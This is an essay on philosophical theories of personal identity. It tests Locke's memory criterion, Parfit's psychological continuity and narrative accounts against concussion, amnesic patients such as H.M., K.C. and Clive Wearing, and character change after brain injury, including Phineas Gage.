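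Transient global amnesia produces much the same pattern without a blow to the head. It mostly affects people over 50. The patient suddenly stops forming new memories and keeps asking the same few questions, such as what day it is and how she got there. But she knows who she is, recognises her family and can often carry on with a complicated task. Most attacks last several hours, and under the criteria that John Hodges and Charles Warlow published in 1990, they must end within 24 hours. Afterwards she usually has a permanent gap in her memory. For a philosopher this is in one way a cleaner case than concussion, because the patient otherwise thinks clearly.

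### Who played the last half hour?

Suppose a footballer called Sam collides with an opponent in a Saturday evening match. He stays on his feet and plays the last half hour, although he should come off, since Patricios and colleagues list amnesia among the signs for removing a player immediately. He passes sensibly, can still remember his breakfast, and at one point deliberately kicks the opponent. Then he goes home to bed. On Sunday he remembers Saturday morning but nothing after the collision. This pattern is not unusual. In the American data, 47 of the 375 injuries caused post-traumatic amnesia without any retrograde amnesia.

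According to the memory criterion, a later person is the same person as an earlier one if and only if the later one can remember an experience the earlier one had. Philosophers often attribute this view to Locke, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he may not have held it. By this rule, Sam on Sunday is not the person who played the last half hour. Locke would add that he is the same *man*, because the same living body was on the pitch and in the bed.

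Locke considered a similar case in his *Essay*. Courts punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he never remembers it, which suggests that the drunk man and the sober man are the same person. Locke replied that a court can't tell real forgetting from pretence. Witnesses can prove what the defendant did, but he can't prove that he has forgotten it. Locke thought it reasonable to suppose that nobody will have to answer for "what he knows nothing of" at the Last Judgement, when there are no more secrets.

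Locke's friend William Molyneux suggested a simpler reason for punishing the drunkard, that getting drunk is itself a crime and one crime can't excuse another. Locke replied in 1694 that this reason didn't help him, because if it is right to punish a man for something that everyone agrees he is not conscious of having done, "it overturns my hypothesis".

Sam's kick is a harder case for the hypothesis than the drunkard is. Sam was not to blame for his concussion, and a doctor's notes could be good evidence that his amnesia is real, so Locke's point about pretence may not apply. On Locke's principle, a disciplinary panel that believed the doctor would have to let Sam off, because someone else did the kicking. The panel might well be lenient anyway, but probably because a concussed player is confused and has less control over himself. That excuse depends on his state when he kicked, not on what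 he remembers on Sunday. If he had instead kicked the opponent with a clear head a few seconds before the collision, then lost the memory to retrograde amnesia, few people would think the amnesia excused him.

### Reid's officer

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, published the best-known objection to the memory criterion in 1785. He imagined a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard in his first campaign as a young officer, and becomes a general late in life. When he captures the standard, the officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. The memory criterion then implies that the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer the same person as the boy, but that the general is not the same person as the boy, which is a contradiction.

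1. The officer remembers an experience of the boy's, so the officer = the boy.
2. The general remembers an experience of the officer's, so the general = the officer.
3. Identity is transitive, so the general = the boy.
4. The general remembers no experience of the boy's, so the general ≠ the boy.

Reid's story doesn't quite establish the fourth step, because the general might remember something else from his schooldays. The Stanford Encyclopedia avoids this problem with the example of a student who pays a library fine, a lawyer who remembers paying it, and an old woman who remembers her legal career but nothing from her youth.

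Sam's case produces the same contradiction within two days. While playing the last half hour, he remembers Saturday's breakfast, so by the criterion he is the person who ate it. On Sunday he remembers the breakfast too, so he is also that person then. Because identity is symmetric and transitive, the Sam of Sunday is the person who played the last half hour. But he remembers none of that half hour, so the criterion also implies that he isn't.

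### Overlapping chains

The usual repair is to let memories connect people to their past selves indirectly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit remarks that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning, although he obviously did. He therefore appeals to overlapping chains of memory. Each day most adults remember something of the day before, and these links connect a woman with herself twenty years ago even if she remembers nothing from that far back. On this view, the general is the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy.

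Parfit counts other psychological links besides memory. An intention is linked to the later act that carries it out, and a person's earlier and later selves are linked by any belief, desire or character trait the person keeps. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links like these, and it comes in degrees. Two successive days might be connected by several thousand links or by only one, and Parfit thinks one is too few for the same person to exist on both days.

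Parfit counts a person as *strongly* connected from one day to the next when there are at least half as many direct links between the two days as almost everyone in real life has between any day and the next. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, since a man can be strongly connected with himself yesterday, and so on back through each day, without being strongly connected with himself twenty years ago. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. It is transitive, because two chains joined end to end make a longer chain. On Parfit's full criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if the two are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched.

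Parfit explains the point about causes with another head injury. A climber is knocked unconscious in a fall, and afterwards he learns from his companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years later the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his impression comes from the companion's story, so it isn't a memory. Sam could acquire similar impressions of the last half hour by watching a video of the match, but they wouldn't connect him with that half hour in the ordinary way either.

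### Why the lost half hour is still a problem

Chains of memory can reach an experience that someone remembered for a while and then forgot. Parfit (1973) had earlier made this point about an entire forgotten day, which a chain can still reach if memories connect each day to the next without a break. But Sam did not remember the half hour the next day, so no later memory links back to it. While he was playing, he could presumably remember what had happened a few seconds before, but that chain of short links ended when he fell asleep and did not continue to Sunday.

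If only memories count, Saturday morning is therefore connected with the half hour and with Sunday, but the half hour is not connected with Sunday. Sam's memories fork, unlike the general's, which form a line. If chains have to run forwards in time, continuity again fails to be transitive, because Sam in the morning is continuous with Sam in the half hour and with Sam on Sunday, but those two are not continuous with each other.

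A defender could let a chain run backwards from the half hour to the morning and then forwards to Sunday, since the idea of an overlapping chain allows this. But such a chain would also connect two people who had both inherited one man's memories, as in philosophers' stories about division. The rule against branching would then have to exclude them without excluding Sam, which it could do by forbidding only branches that exist at the same time. This gives the right result, but it is odd that the Sam who kicked the opponent would be the Sam of Sunday only because both remember the same breakfast.

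### Parfit's sleeping pill

Parfit had a very similar experience with sleeping pills that leave a person awake for an hour but with no later memory of the second half. During that half hour, he writes, the person who will wake up in his bed "will not be psychologically continuous with me as I am now", but will be continuous with him as he was half an hour earlier. He calls the half hour a psychological branch-line. If he solves a practical problem during it, he has to write himself a letter, as if to someone else, and leave it where he is bound to see it, because he will not remember any intention he forms. He once found such a letter underneath his razor and had no memory of writing it.

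Parfit still calls the person who woke up and found the letter in the morning "myself", and claims only that in some respects the relation is like a relation to another person. He uses the case to make an imaginary one less frightening. In the imaginary case, a machine has copied a man who will die within days. The copy is continuous with the man as he was when the machine scanned him, but not with the man as he is now. Parfit argues that this lack of continuity should not trouble the dying man very much, since losing the end of an evening is a minor matter.

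By Parfit's own definitions, however, the person who takes the pill seems to be continuous with the person who wakes up. A belief that someone keeps counts as a direct link, and the pill leaves nearly all beliefs alone. The same is true of Sam's concussion. On Sunday he speaks the same language, loves the same people, can still take a free kick, and has the short temper he showed during the match. Suppose that a normal day has 5,000 links and that 1,000 of them are memories of particular experiences. Even if Sam loses all 1,000, he keeps 4,000, which is well above the threshold of 2,500. So Sam during the half hour is strongly connected with Sam on Sunday, and the chain does not need to go through breakfast.

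Perhaps Parfit was thinking only of what was new in the half hour, such as the solution to the problem and the intention to act on it. His remark is true of these, since they don't last until the morning. But this reading weakens his comparison. The sleeper's older beliefs stay in his brain throughout the half hour, which is why he still has them in the morning. The copy's beliefs come from an earlier scan, so none of them depend on what the dying man believes in his last days.

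### What beliefs and skills can carry

The figures for Sam's links are invented, and other figures could give a different answer. If 3,000 of the 5,000 links were memories, losing them would leave 2,000, below the threshold. Nobody knows how to count links. Sam's knowledge of English, for example, could be one link or many thousands. Parfit concedes that no precise definition of "enough" would be plausible, and people are far more certain that Sam survived the match than they could be about any count.

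Relying on beliefs and skills also means giving up the idea that made Locke's view attractive, that an action is mine because I am conscious of it as mine. If lasting beliefs, traits and skills are enough, then Sam did the kicking even though he will never be able to recall it. Parfit accepts this, and allows that a person could survive complete amnesia, which he takes Locke to have denied. It is harder to say whether the remaining beliefs, traits and skills are enough when someone permanently loses nearly all their personal memories.

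Lasting beliefs also let the psychological account explain how a person persists through dreamless sleep. The Stanford Encyclopedia formulates this as a condition of causal dependence, under which someone's present mental states connect her with an earlier time if they exist largely because of her mental states at that time. Sam's beliefs on Sunday meet this condition because they exist largely because of Sam's mental states during the half hour.

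The causal condition matters a lot here because beliefs and skills are much less distinctive of one person than memories are. A teammate might share Sam's language, politics, temper and free kick. Sunday's beliefs are Sam's and not the teammate's because they come from Sam's earlier beliefs, which normally happens because his brain goes on storing them. Parfit observes that if the psychological criterion requires the normal cause, it agrees in most cases with a criterion that requires enough of the same living brain. On the psychological account, Sam can therefore count as the person who played the half hour, but mostly because of something the embodied mind account already requires.

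### One animal, one stream of experience

For an animalist, a single organism ate the breakfast, kicked the opponent and woke up on Sunday, whatever it remembers. Animalists can also argue against Locke's view that the person is distinct from the organism. Sam's organism had a working brain and was choosing when to pass, so it seems to have been thinking. If Locke is right, there were two thinkers where there appeared to be one, and it is hard to see how either could know which one it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the too-many-thinkers objection, and it applies to modern psychological accounts as well. The most common reply is that human organisms don't think at all, which is hard to believe of something with a healthy human brain.

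The phenomenal account also implies that Sam played the half hour. He never lost consciousness, so his experience continued from before the collision until he fell asleep, and his capacity for experience lasted through the night. Concussion is a milder, real version of Duncan's story about the neuroscientist who erases memories mid-thought, since experience continues but leaves no lasting memory. Sam's case also strengthens a doubt about the sleep studies. On Sunday he could report nothing from a half hour in which witnesses saw him running and heard him talking, so a sleeper's blank report is poor evidence that she experienced nothing.

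Players who black out are more of a problem for Duncan. If for five seconds no stimulation could have woken a player, then his verdict on Aurora applies to her too, and the person who got up was someone new. Duncan could answer that concussion only disturbs the brain's chemistry, so recovery is like an anaesthetic wearing off. That may be true of many blackouts, but a concussion can also damage nerve fibres, and it would be very strange if a player's survival depended on whether it had damaged certain fibres. Dainton's less strict version, which accepts a defective capacity, avoids this result.

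## People who lose nearly all their personal memories

Sam lost half an hour of memories, but a few patients have lost nearly every memory of their own experiences, or the ability to form new ones, while much of the rest of their minds kept working. If a person's survival depends on memory, these patients should fail to survive.

### Remembering and knowing

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of long-term memory. Procedural memory covers skills, such as riding a bicycle. In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving divided the memory that people can put into words into episodic and semantic memory. Episodic memory is memory of particular past experiences, including where and when they happened, and it usually comes with a sense of living through them again. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts, without any record of how one learnt them. In *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, Klein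 and Nichols (2012) give remembering eating chicken for supper yesterday as an example of episodic memory, and knowing that grapes are edible as an example of semantic memory.

Some semantic memories are about oneself. A woman may know that she was born in Leeds, but she knows it in the same way as she knows that Napoleon was born in Corsica. The memory criterion requires the later person to remember an experience that the earlier one had. Knowing facts about someone's life can't be enough, or biographers would be identical with the people they write about. So the criterion requires episodic memory, and a patient who loses that but keeps the facts is a direct test of the criterion.

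### H.M.

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had epileptic seizures from the age of ten, and drugs could not control them. According to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, the surgeon William Scoville had noticed that removing part of the medial temporal lobe on one side of the brain reduced seizures in two psychotic women. H.M.'s EEG showed no single source for his seizures, so in 1953 Scoville removed tissue from both sides, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures eased, but afterwards H.M. could keep new information in mind for only about 30 seconds.

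Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported the results in 1957. As *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* describes them, tests found no deficits in H.M.'s abstract thinking, perception or reasoning. But he did very badly when asked to recall things without prompts, and practice did not help him learn which items went together. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* adds that he could not recognise the hospital staff or find the bathroom, and had forgotten that his favourite uncle had died three years earlier. His personality and general knowledge seemed unaffected. He could still learn new motor skills, and he learnt the layout of his house by walking around it every day.

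H.M. also kept some memories of his childhood. Klein and Nichols quote a biographer whom he happily told about shooting guns, including a rifle with a scope, behind the family's house in Connecticut. Some of these stories may have become facts he knew about himself rather than experiences he relived, but he clearly believed he had been the boy with the rifle.

H.M.'s case is like Sam's lost half hour, repeated all day for 55 years. At lunch he remembered the rifle, as he had at breakfast, but he remembered nothing of breakfast itself. Memory could connect the two meals only indirectly, through his childhood, which is odd in the same way as the connection through Sam's breakfast.

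### K.C.

Kent Cochrane, or K.C., could not recall any such scenes from his childhood. In 1981, when he was 30, a motorcycle accident left him unconscious for three days. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) describes an examination of his brain after he died at 62. His right hippocampus was 91% smaller and his left 83% smaller than the average for healthy people of about that age. Several other regions were damaged too.

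K.C. lost his episodic memories from his entire life. Researchers took him to houses he had lived in and schools he had attended, but no memories returned. In family photographs, he could name people he had known before the accident but could not recall anything about the occasions. He did no better than chance in a recognition test about events in his own past.

He kept many abilities. His IQ was average, and he could play chess and the piano. He could find his way around a neighbourhood he had learnt long before the accident, although he couldn't pick out photographs of houses he had often visited there. After seeing the material repeatedly, he could recall his former colleagues' names and technical terms from his old job, but he couldn't remember working with anyone. He also learnt some new computer skills with a great deal of repetition.

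K.C.'s personality also changed. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as polite, friendly and rather reserved, whereas before the accident he had been an extrovert who sought thrills. Anyone who doubts that K.C. survived could therefore cite his change of character as well as his amnesia.

### Whether K.C. was stuck in time

Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. After fifteen seconds K.C. said he didn't know, and described his state of mind as "blank". He compared it to being told to fetch a chair from a room with nothing in it. Scientists and philosophers have often concluded from cases like his that people without episodic memory are trapped in a permanent present. If that were true, K.C. might not count as a person by Locke's definition, which requires a person to be able to consider itself the same thinking thing at different times.

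Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014), in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, dispute this. K.C. told one of them that he couldn't change the past but could change the future "by doing different things". He also placed fifteen events from his life on a timeline covering about twenty years, and put ten of them in the right order. Four of the other five were events he didn't know about, including having his hair permed. But he placed events too close together and too near the present, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

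Someone might learn to talk about time in this way without caring about it, so the researchers also looked at K.C.'s attitudes and choices. On a standard questionnaire, he scored in the lowest percentile on living for present pleasure, and his highest scores were for thinking positively about the past and looking to the future. He then chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. He should always have taken the money now if he had no grasp of the future, or the larger sum if he didn't care when it came. Instead, he was willing to wait if the later sum was big enough, and his choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of healthy people his age.

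Another test concerned regret. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. These preferences are inconsistent under the usual rules of decision theory, because the second pair of options is the first with both probabilities divided by four. One explanation is that people anticipate how much they would regret gambling away a certain gain. K.C. had the same preferences, which Craver and colleagues count as some evidence that he was sensitive to future regret. Gao and colleagues point out that the result could equally mean that regret does not explain these preferences in anyone. K.C. could define regret, but he could not name a single thing that he or his mother might regret.

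The choices about waiting for money are better evidence. They show that K.C. knew he had a future and took it into account, though not that it felt to him as it does to other people. So K.C. seems to have been a person by Locke's definition, even though the memory criterion does not connect him with anyone who existed before the accident.

### Clive Wearing

The English musician Clive Wearing may have the most severe amnesia on record. In March 1985, when he was in his mid-forties, a herpes virus infected his brain and damaged areas involved in memory. Sacks (2007) writes in *The Abyss* that the infection left him with a memory span of only seconds. His wife Deborah noticed that he saw and heard normally but seemed unable to hold on to any impression for longer than a blink.

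Wearing kept his musical ability and could still play the keyboard. *Dense amnesia in a professional musician following Herpes simplex virus encephalitis* (Wilson, Baddeley and Kapur, 1995) was the first clinical report to describe lasting amnesia in a highly talented professional musician. Wearing also remained attached to his wife, and greeted her with delight whenever she came into the room, even if she had only just left it.

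For years Wearing kept a diary in which he repeatedly wrote that he was now awake for the first time, often crossing out the previous entry, in which he had made the same claim. But he had written the earlier entries himself, and Deborah had seen him do it, so there were earlier experiences for a phenomenal account to connect with his present one. That account implies that he persisted, because he continued to have experiences, or the capacity for them, even though he did not remember them. A strict memory criterion would instead imply something close to what he wrote, with a new person beginning every few seconds.

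### Knowing one's own character

People with severe amnesia often still know what they are like. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., a woman who temporarily lost access to her episodic memories after a head injury. She judged her own personality traits during the amnesia and again after it had passed, and her answers were consistent.

Another patient, D.B., could not recall a single event from his life after a cardiac arrest that probably starved his brain of oxygen. Klein and two colleagues asked him on two occasions how well various traits described him, and his two sets of answers correlated at 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. His answers correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him. The figures for people of the same age without amnesia were 0.74 and 0.62, so D.B. knew his character about as well as they knew theirs.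 He could not have worked it out by recalling how he had behaved, so Klein proposes that the brain stores summaries, such as "usually stubborn", separately from the episodes they summarise.

W.J. and D.B. could in principle have been relying on summaries formed before they fell ill, but K.C. can't have been. When Tulving asked him to describe himself, he described the quiet man he had become rather than the daredevil he had been. He must have learnt about his new character without remembering any of the occasions when he showed it.

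These results help answer the characterization question, which is about what someone is like. Klein and Nichols suggest that trait knowledge may also support a person's feeling of continuing through time. But someone could know that he is stubborn and generous without knowing that he has ever existed before, and Klein's group described D.B. as unaware that he had a past. A psychological account that counts lasting character traits as links can count D.B.'s stubbornness even if he doesn't know about it, because people can have traits without knowing that they do.

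### Butler's charge and quasi-memory

These patients' cases suggest that a person can persist without episodic memory. Butler had a more basic objection: memory can't make someone the same person, because it presupposes that he is. A man who thinks he is Napoleon may seem to remember the Battle of Austerlitz. The memory criterion has to exclude him, so it must require real memories, not just apparent ones. But only someone who fought at Austerlitz can really remember fighting there. To tell whether the man really remembers the battle, we must already know whether he is the person who was there, which is what the criterion was meant to determine.

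In 1970 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker answered this by introducing a broader notion, quasi-memory, whose definition does not mention identity. In Parfit's version, I have an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if:

1. I seem to remember having the experience.
2. Someone did have it.
3. My apparent memory depends causally on that experience, in the right kind of way.

Ordinary memories are then quasi-memories of one's own experiences. The man who thinks he is Napoleon fails the third condition, because nothing that happened at Austerlitz caused his impression in the right way. Parfit imagined a woman, Jane, whose surgeons give her a copy of the memory traces of a man called Paul. She seems to remember seeing Venice, though Paul has been there and she has not. This is a quasi-memory, and Jane can know that someone saw Venice without concluding that she did.

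The philosopher Marya Schechtman argued in 1990 that this does not work. If Jane takes the experience to be hers, she is deluded. Removing the "nametag" from the memory does not help, because in Schechtman's view its being *mine* is part of its content. The apparent memory can be accurate only if we assume that the person remembering is the person who had the experience, which makes the account circular again.

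### R.B. and the memories that were not his

In 2002 a car hit R.B., a 43-year-old engineer, on his bicycle. It broke his ribs and pelvis and injured his head. He had trouble concentrating and some difficulty with language, and he forgot several days on either side of the accident. He could recall earlier scenes well, but they did not feel like his. Remembering a childhood trip to the beach with his family was like "looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". He had vivid images of studying with friends at MIT, yet he felt he was imagining something his parents had described from their own college days.

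The evidence comes from interviews, not from a test designed to measure the feeling of ownership. Where they could check, Klein and Nichols confirmed with other people that the events R.B. described had happened. He could recall the scenes at will, knew his own traits, could plan for the future, and felt that his memories from after the accident were his own. He was spared some distress when he learnt to walk again, because he did not feel that he had lost an ability. The sense of ownership returned to one memory at a time, in no obvious order, and after about eight months he felt that he owned them all.

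Klein and Nichols use the case of R.B. to answer Schechtman. R.B.'s memory of the beach was accurate and had a normal cause, and he did not doubt its content, so it was not a delusion. But it came without the sense that he had been the child on the beach. If this is right, the content of a memory can be separated from the feeling that the memory is one's own, which Schechtman had denied.

In *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*, Roache doubts that R.B. had ordinary memories with only this one feeling missing. R.B. said that remembering MIT had "the feeling of imagining", which suggests that the scenes did not feel like memories. She also argues that a few abnormal months in one man's life can't show that memory could always lack this feeling. Episodic memory lets people know about their past without inferring it from other evidence, which nobody could do if remembered scenes never felt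 different from imagined ones.

In *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, Klein (2016) replied by quoting more of R.B.'s words. R.B. said it was like "watching a movie about me that I didn't make", and he had no trouble telling these scenes apart from his newer memories. Klein adds that if the scenes had been imagined, an unprecedented number of them would have had to turn into memories within months. This last point doesn't answer Roache, who accepts that they were memories and disputes only how they felt. R.B.'s words fit both interpretations, and it is hard to see how further interviews could have shown which was right.

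It doesn't matter much which of them is right, because all of R.B.'s recollections were of his own experiences, stored in his own brain. *Further thoughts on memory* concludes that reports like his cast doubt on Schechtman's claim but don't prove that memory is a kind of quasi-memory. Butler could accept everything R.B. said and still hold that the beach scene was a real memory, because R.B. was the child, however he felt about it.

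Any answer to Butler has to rely on the third condition. The definition is not circular if we can describe the right kind of cause without referring to the same person, for example as a trace that an experience leaves in a brain and that later produces the recollection. This argument does not depend on R.B.'s case.

R.B.'s case is more useful against the idea that *feeling* identical with someone in the past makes you that person. Klein and Nichols leave open whether he was the same person as the child on the beach, and note that some theories might imply he wasn't. But if he had to feel that a memory was his own to be the person in it, he would have become the MIT student on one day and the child on the beach on another. That is impossible, because the child had grown up to be the student, and identity is transitive, so anyone who is the same person as the student is also the same person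 as the child. R.B. himself said that intellectually he had never doubted that the scenes were part of his life.

### A life story

Schechtman's own theory, in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), gives memory a different role. On her narrative account, people make themselves the persons they are by understanding their lives as unfolding stories, in which past events explain the present and both shape their plans. They don't have to write the story down or tell it aloud, but they should be able to explain parts of it when asked. The story also has to fit the basic facts, so a man does not become Napoleon just because his story includes commanding the French at Austerlitz.

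This does not necessarily leave amnesic patients without an identity, because several of them had at least an outline of a story. K.C. knew that he had finished school, visited New Orleans and lost a brother, and he knew roughly in what order things had happened. But when researchers asked him to retell well-known fairy tales and Bible stories, he could not produce the details. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* (2017) separates two possible reasons for such failures, a shortage of details and an inability to connect them, and its title gives the conclusion that the ability to build a narrative survives. R.B. had a full and accurate story, but for some months he felt as if it were about somebody else. Wearing had the least material for a story, since he lost track of each moment as it passed.

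If having a life story comes in degrees, it is a poor candidate for what makes someone numerically the same person. Wearing's infection may have destroyed most of his story, but Deborah did not think that her husband had died and a stranger now had his body. Explaining identity by life story is also circular, in much the same way as the account Butler criticised. K.C. could have memorised the facts of another man's biography just as he knew the facts of his own. His own story was his because its events had happened to him, so the story can't be what made him the person they happened to.

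Schechtman offered her 1996 account as an answer to the characterization question, not the persistence question. The patients support part of that answer, because losing the story of one's life is a terrible loss even for someone who survives it. It is less clear that everyone needs a story. Galen Strawson, who feels that his present self was not there in his past, has argued that some people live good lives without seeing them as narratives. But Strawson's memory works normally, so he can recall his past when he needs to, which Wearing could not do.

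### Memory accounts and psychological accounts

A committed Lockean can still say K.C. was the same man as the motorcyclist but not the same person. Yet the fear people feel in Williams's story of the captor would also make sense before real surgery. If Scoville had warned H.M. that the operation would ruin his memory and leave him with a terrible headache, H.M. would have had good reason to dread the headache as his own.

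If that is right, a person can survive without episodic memories of the past, and the memory criterion is false. Allowing overlapping chains of memory, which solves the case of Reid's general, does not help here, because after the accident K.C. had no episodic memories from before it that could form part of a chain.

Psychological accounts that include more than memory handle K.C.'s case better. Shoemaker regarded remembering as a very important way of retaining a mental state, but only one of several. K.C. kept his language, his knowledge of his family and his ability to play chess because the motorcyclist had learnt them before the accident. After the accident he was strongly connected with himself from one day to the next, since his beliefs hardly changed. The only doubt is whether enough psychological links survived the accident itself to meet Parfit's threshold, and nobody can say whether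 they did.

Roache also worries that psychological accounts probably owe much of their appeal to the memory accounts they grew out of. Remembering a first kiss seems to make a person directly aware of having been there, whereas knowing the rules of chess does not. The psychological account can still give the right answer about K.C. without appealing to episodic memory, but it then loses the feature that made it seem obvious. As with Sam, K.C.'s remaining beliefs and skills connect him with his past only because the same brain kept storing them. Animalism and the embodied mind account reach the same answer more directly, because the organism stayed alive and enough of the brain kept supporting consciousness.

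That is a reason to prefer those accounts, but it doesn't refute the psychological one. Refuting it would require a patient who had lost skills, beliefs, attachments and character traits as well as memories, and was still clearly the same person. Even Wearing, who lost more than the others, could play the piano and knew his wife.

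## Brain injury that changes character

Some brain injuries leave memory largely intact but change the patient's character. Psychologists have studied what people mean when they say that such a patient is not the same person, and whether people think identity depends on moral character. Discussions usually start with Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman.

### Phineas Gage

In September 1848, Gage, who was 25, was packing explosives into a hole in a rock near Cavendish, Vermont, when a spark set off the powder. The blast drove his tamping iron, a pointed rod more than a metre long, through his left cheek and out of the top of his head. Most of what we know about the effects comes from *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1868), by his doctor, John Harlow. Gage spoke within a few minutes, rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart, and climbed the stairs with help.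 Infection then nearly killed him, and his friends had a coffin ready. But about a month after the accident, he correctly remembered events from before and after it.

By the following spring, Gage was physically well and asked for his job back. His employers had considered him their most capable foreman, but they turned him down because his mind had changed so much. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". Harlow describes him as "fitful, irreverent", sometimes grossly profane, impatient with advice, and always making plans that he soon dropped.

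Later writers made the change much more dramatic. In *Phineas Gage*, Macmillan (2008) combined modern accounts into a composite portrait of a violent, boastful drunk who cannot settle to work and drifts around fairgrounds until he dies penniless. There are only four primary sources, and none supports this picture. Harlow's summary of the psychological changes is under 200 words long. The psychologist Richard Griggs checked 23 recent textbooks and found distortions, omissions or errors in most of them, according to the British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don’t tell you about Phineas Gage*.

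Gage worked for about 18 months at a livery stable in New Hampshire, then went to Chile to drive stagecoaches. In the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation*, Macmillan uses an 1860 advertisement to work out what the job involved. The coach left Valparaíso at four in the morning and took 13 hours to reach Santiago. The driver had to load the luggage, collect the fares and keep the passengers comfortable, and Gage did this in a country whose language and customs were new to him. Henry Trevitt, an American doctor who knew him there, reported "no impairment whatever" of his mental faculties. Macmillan thinks the strict routine helped Gage regain control of his behaviour, as similar routines do in some modern rehabilitation programmes. Gage moved restlessly from job to job only in his last months, after he began having the seizures that killed him in 1860.

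The records therefore support a marked change of character soon after the accident and years of steady, demanding work later. It is less clear how fully Gage recovered. Trevitt's opinion survives as a single sentence in another doctor's report, and there is no sign that he knew Gage before the injury. Macmillan says Gage worked in Chile for about seven years, but a note apparently in Gage's handwriting suggests he was still in the United States in August 1854, which would reduce his time in Chile to about five years. Harlow thought the mental recovery was "only partial", though he does not describe how Gage behaved in Chile.

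Gage's friends probably did not mean that he had ceased to exist. His later recovery makes that reading even less plausible. Macmillan concludes that he eventually "came close enough to being Gage again". If the change of character had ended Gage's existence, then either he began to exist again while driving coaches in Chile, or the driver was a third person who resembled him. It is much simpler to say that one man changed for the worse and then improved.

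### What survivors and relatives say

Personality changes are common after a traumatic brain injury, but estimates vary widely. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, reviewed 101 studies and combined the figures from 17. In the nine that defined personality change broadly, about 68% of patients had changed. This estimate fell to 42.5% when the researchers adjusted for possible unpublished studies, and rose to 73.7% when they left out one unusual study. About 28% of patients qualified for a diagnosis of personality disorder caused by the injury, and that figure was more stable. Irritability was the most often reported sign, but some studies also counted depression or fatigue, which are not usually considered part of personality.

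In one group of severely injured patients, relatives reported a change in personality in 60% of 55 patients after one year and in 74% of 42 patients after five. Another study, which began with 19 severely injured patients, asked patients and relatives five years after the injury whether the patient had changed. Most people in both groups thought so, but there was almost no agreement between them on which traits had changed. Two studies that used a standard personality questionnaire found few changes within the first year. So a relative can feel strongly that someone has changed even when the patient doesn't report the same change and a questionnaire doesn't show it.

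Mascialino, Cañadas and colleagues (2022), in *Self-concept 6 months after traumatic brain injury*, measured how much patients felt they had changed since their injury. They asked 33 patients in Ecuador to suggest pairs of opposites, such as happy and sad, and to add others from a list. The patients then used these pairs to rate their present self, their self before the injury and the self they would like to be. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible difference), the average distance between the present and former selves was 0.39. Patients who reported a greater distance tended to be more depressed and less satisfied with their lives. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the distance was due to the injury, and the scale measures only qualitative similarity.

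Partners sometimes describe a more radical break. Riley (2016), in *The partner's experience of traumatic brain injury and its recovery*, reports that some feel they are living with a stranger whose personality they have to learn. Some stop loving the injured person and stay only because they feel they ought to, while others say the injury brought them closer together. A woman who stays with her husband because of a promise she made him years ago must think he is the man she made it to, even if he now feels like a stranger.

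The wording of individual remarks also tends to fit similarity better than numerical identity. In *Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage and Clinical Decision-Making* (2023), a relative of a woman with a brain haemorrhage said "She will no longer exist". Taken alone, this sounds like a denial of numerical identity, but the relative added that "she's just someone different", which still treats the patient as the woman who changed. A relative in *‘A Completely Different Person’* (2025) similarly said that a stroke patient was a different person, but "not physically". In *I’m Happy, Considering What I’ve Been Through* (2026), one theme among patients was not being "completely the same" as before. That phrase makes sense only if it is about similarity, because numerical identity doesn't come in degrees.

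A student in *The Impact of a Recent Concussion on College-Aged Individuals with Co-Occurring Anxiety* (2023) recalled snapping at her mother and thinking "this isn't me but I couldn't change it". She could feel detached from her behaviour without believing that it was someone else's, as R.B. could with memories that felt like another person's.

In *Supported storytelling through the ‘Life Threads’ approach for family members* (2026), relatives of people with brain injuries described how caring for them had changed their own lives. One said "I know I'm not the person I was before the brain injury". This relative's own brain was undamaged, and nobody would conclude that the relative had ceased to exist. If "not the person I was" means only a great change here, similar words may well mean the same when relatives use them about a patient. However, these remarks come from interviews about illness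 and care, and relatives might have answered differently if asked directly about numerical identity.

How people talk about change can also affect a family's hopes. *I am not my self* (2026) argues that it is misleading to speak of the self as a thing that illness can damage or take away, and that clinicians should instead describe a changed way of living in the world. That may be good advice, but a theory of persistence has to rest on whether the patient still exists, regardless of which description is more encouraging.

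### Moral character in imagined cases

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols changed one feature of an imagined person while keeping the others fixed. In one example, a man called Jim can no longer remember anything from before an accident but otherwise thinks and acts as he did. Participants had to say whether he was still the same person. Across five experiments, they judged that losing moral traits such as honesty or empathy changed who someone was more than losing memories, preferences or desires did. Strohminger and Nichols later reported a similar pattern among relatives of people with dementia.

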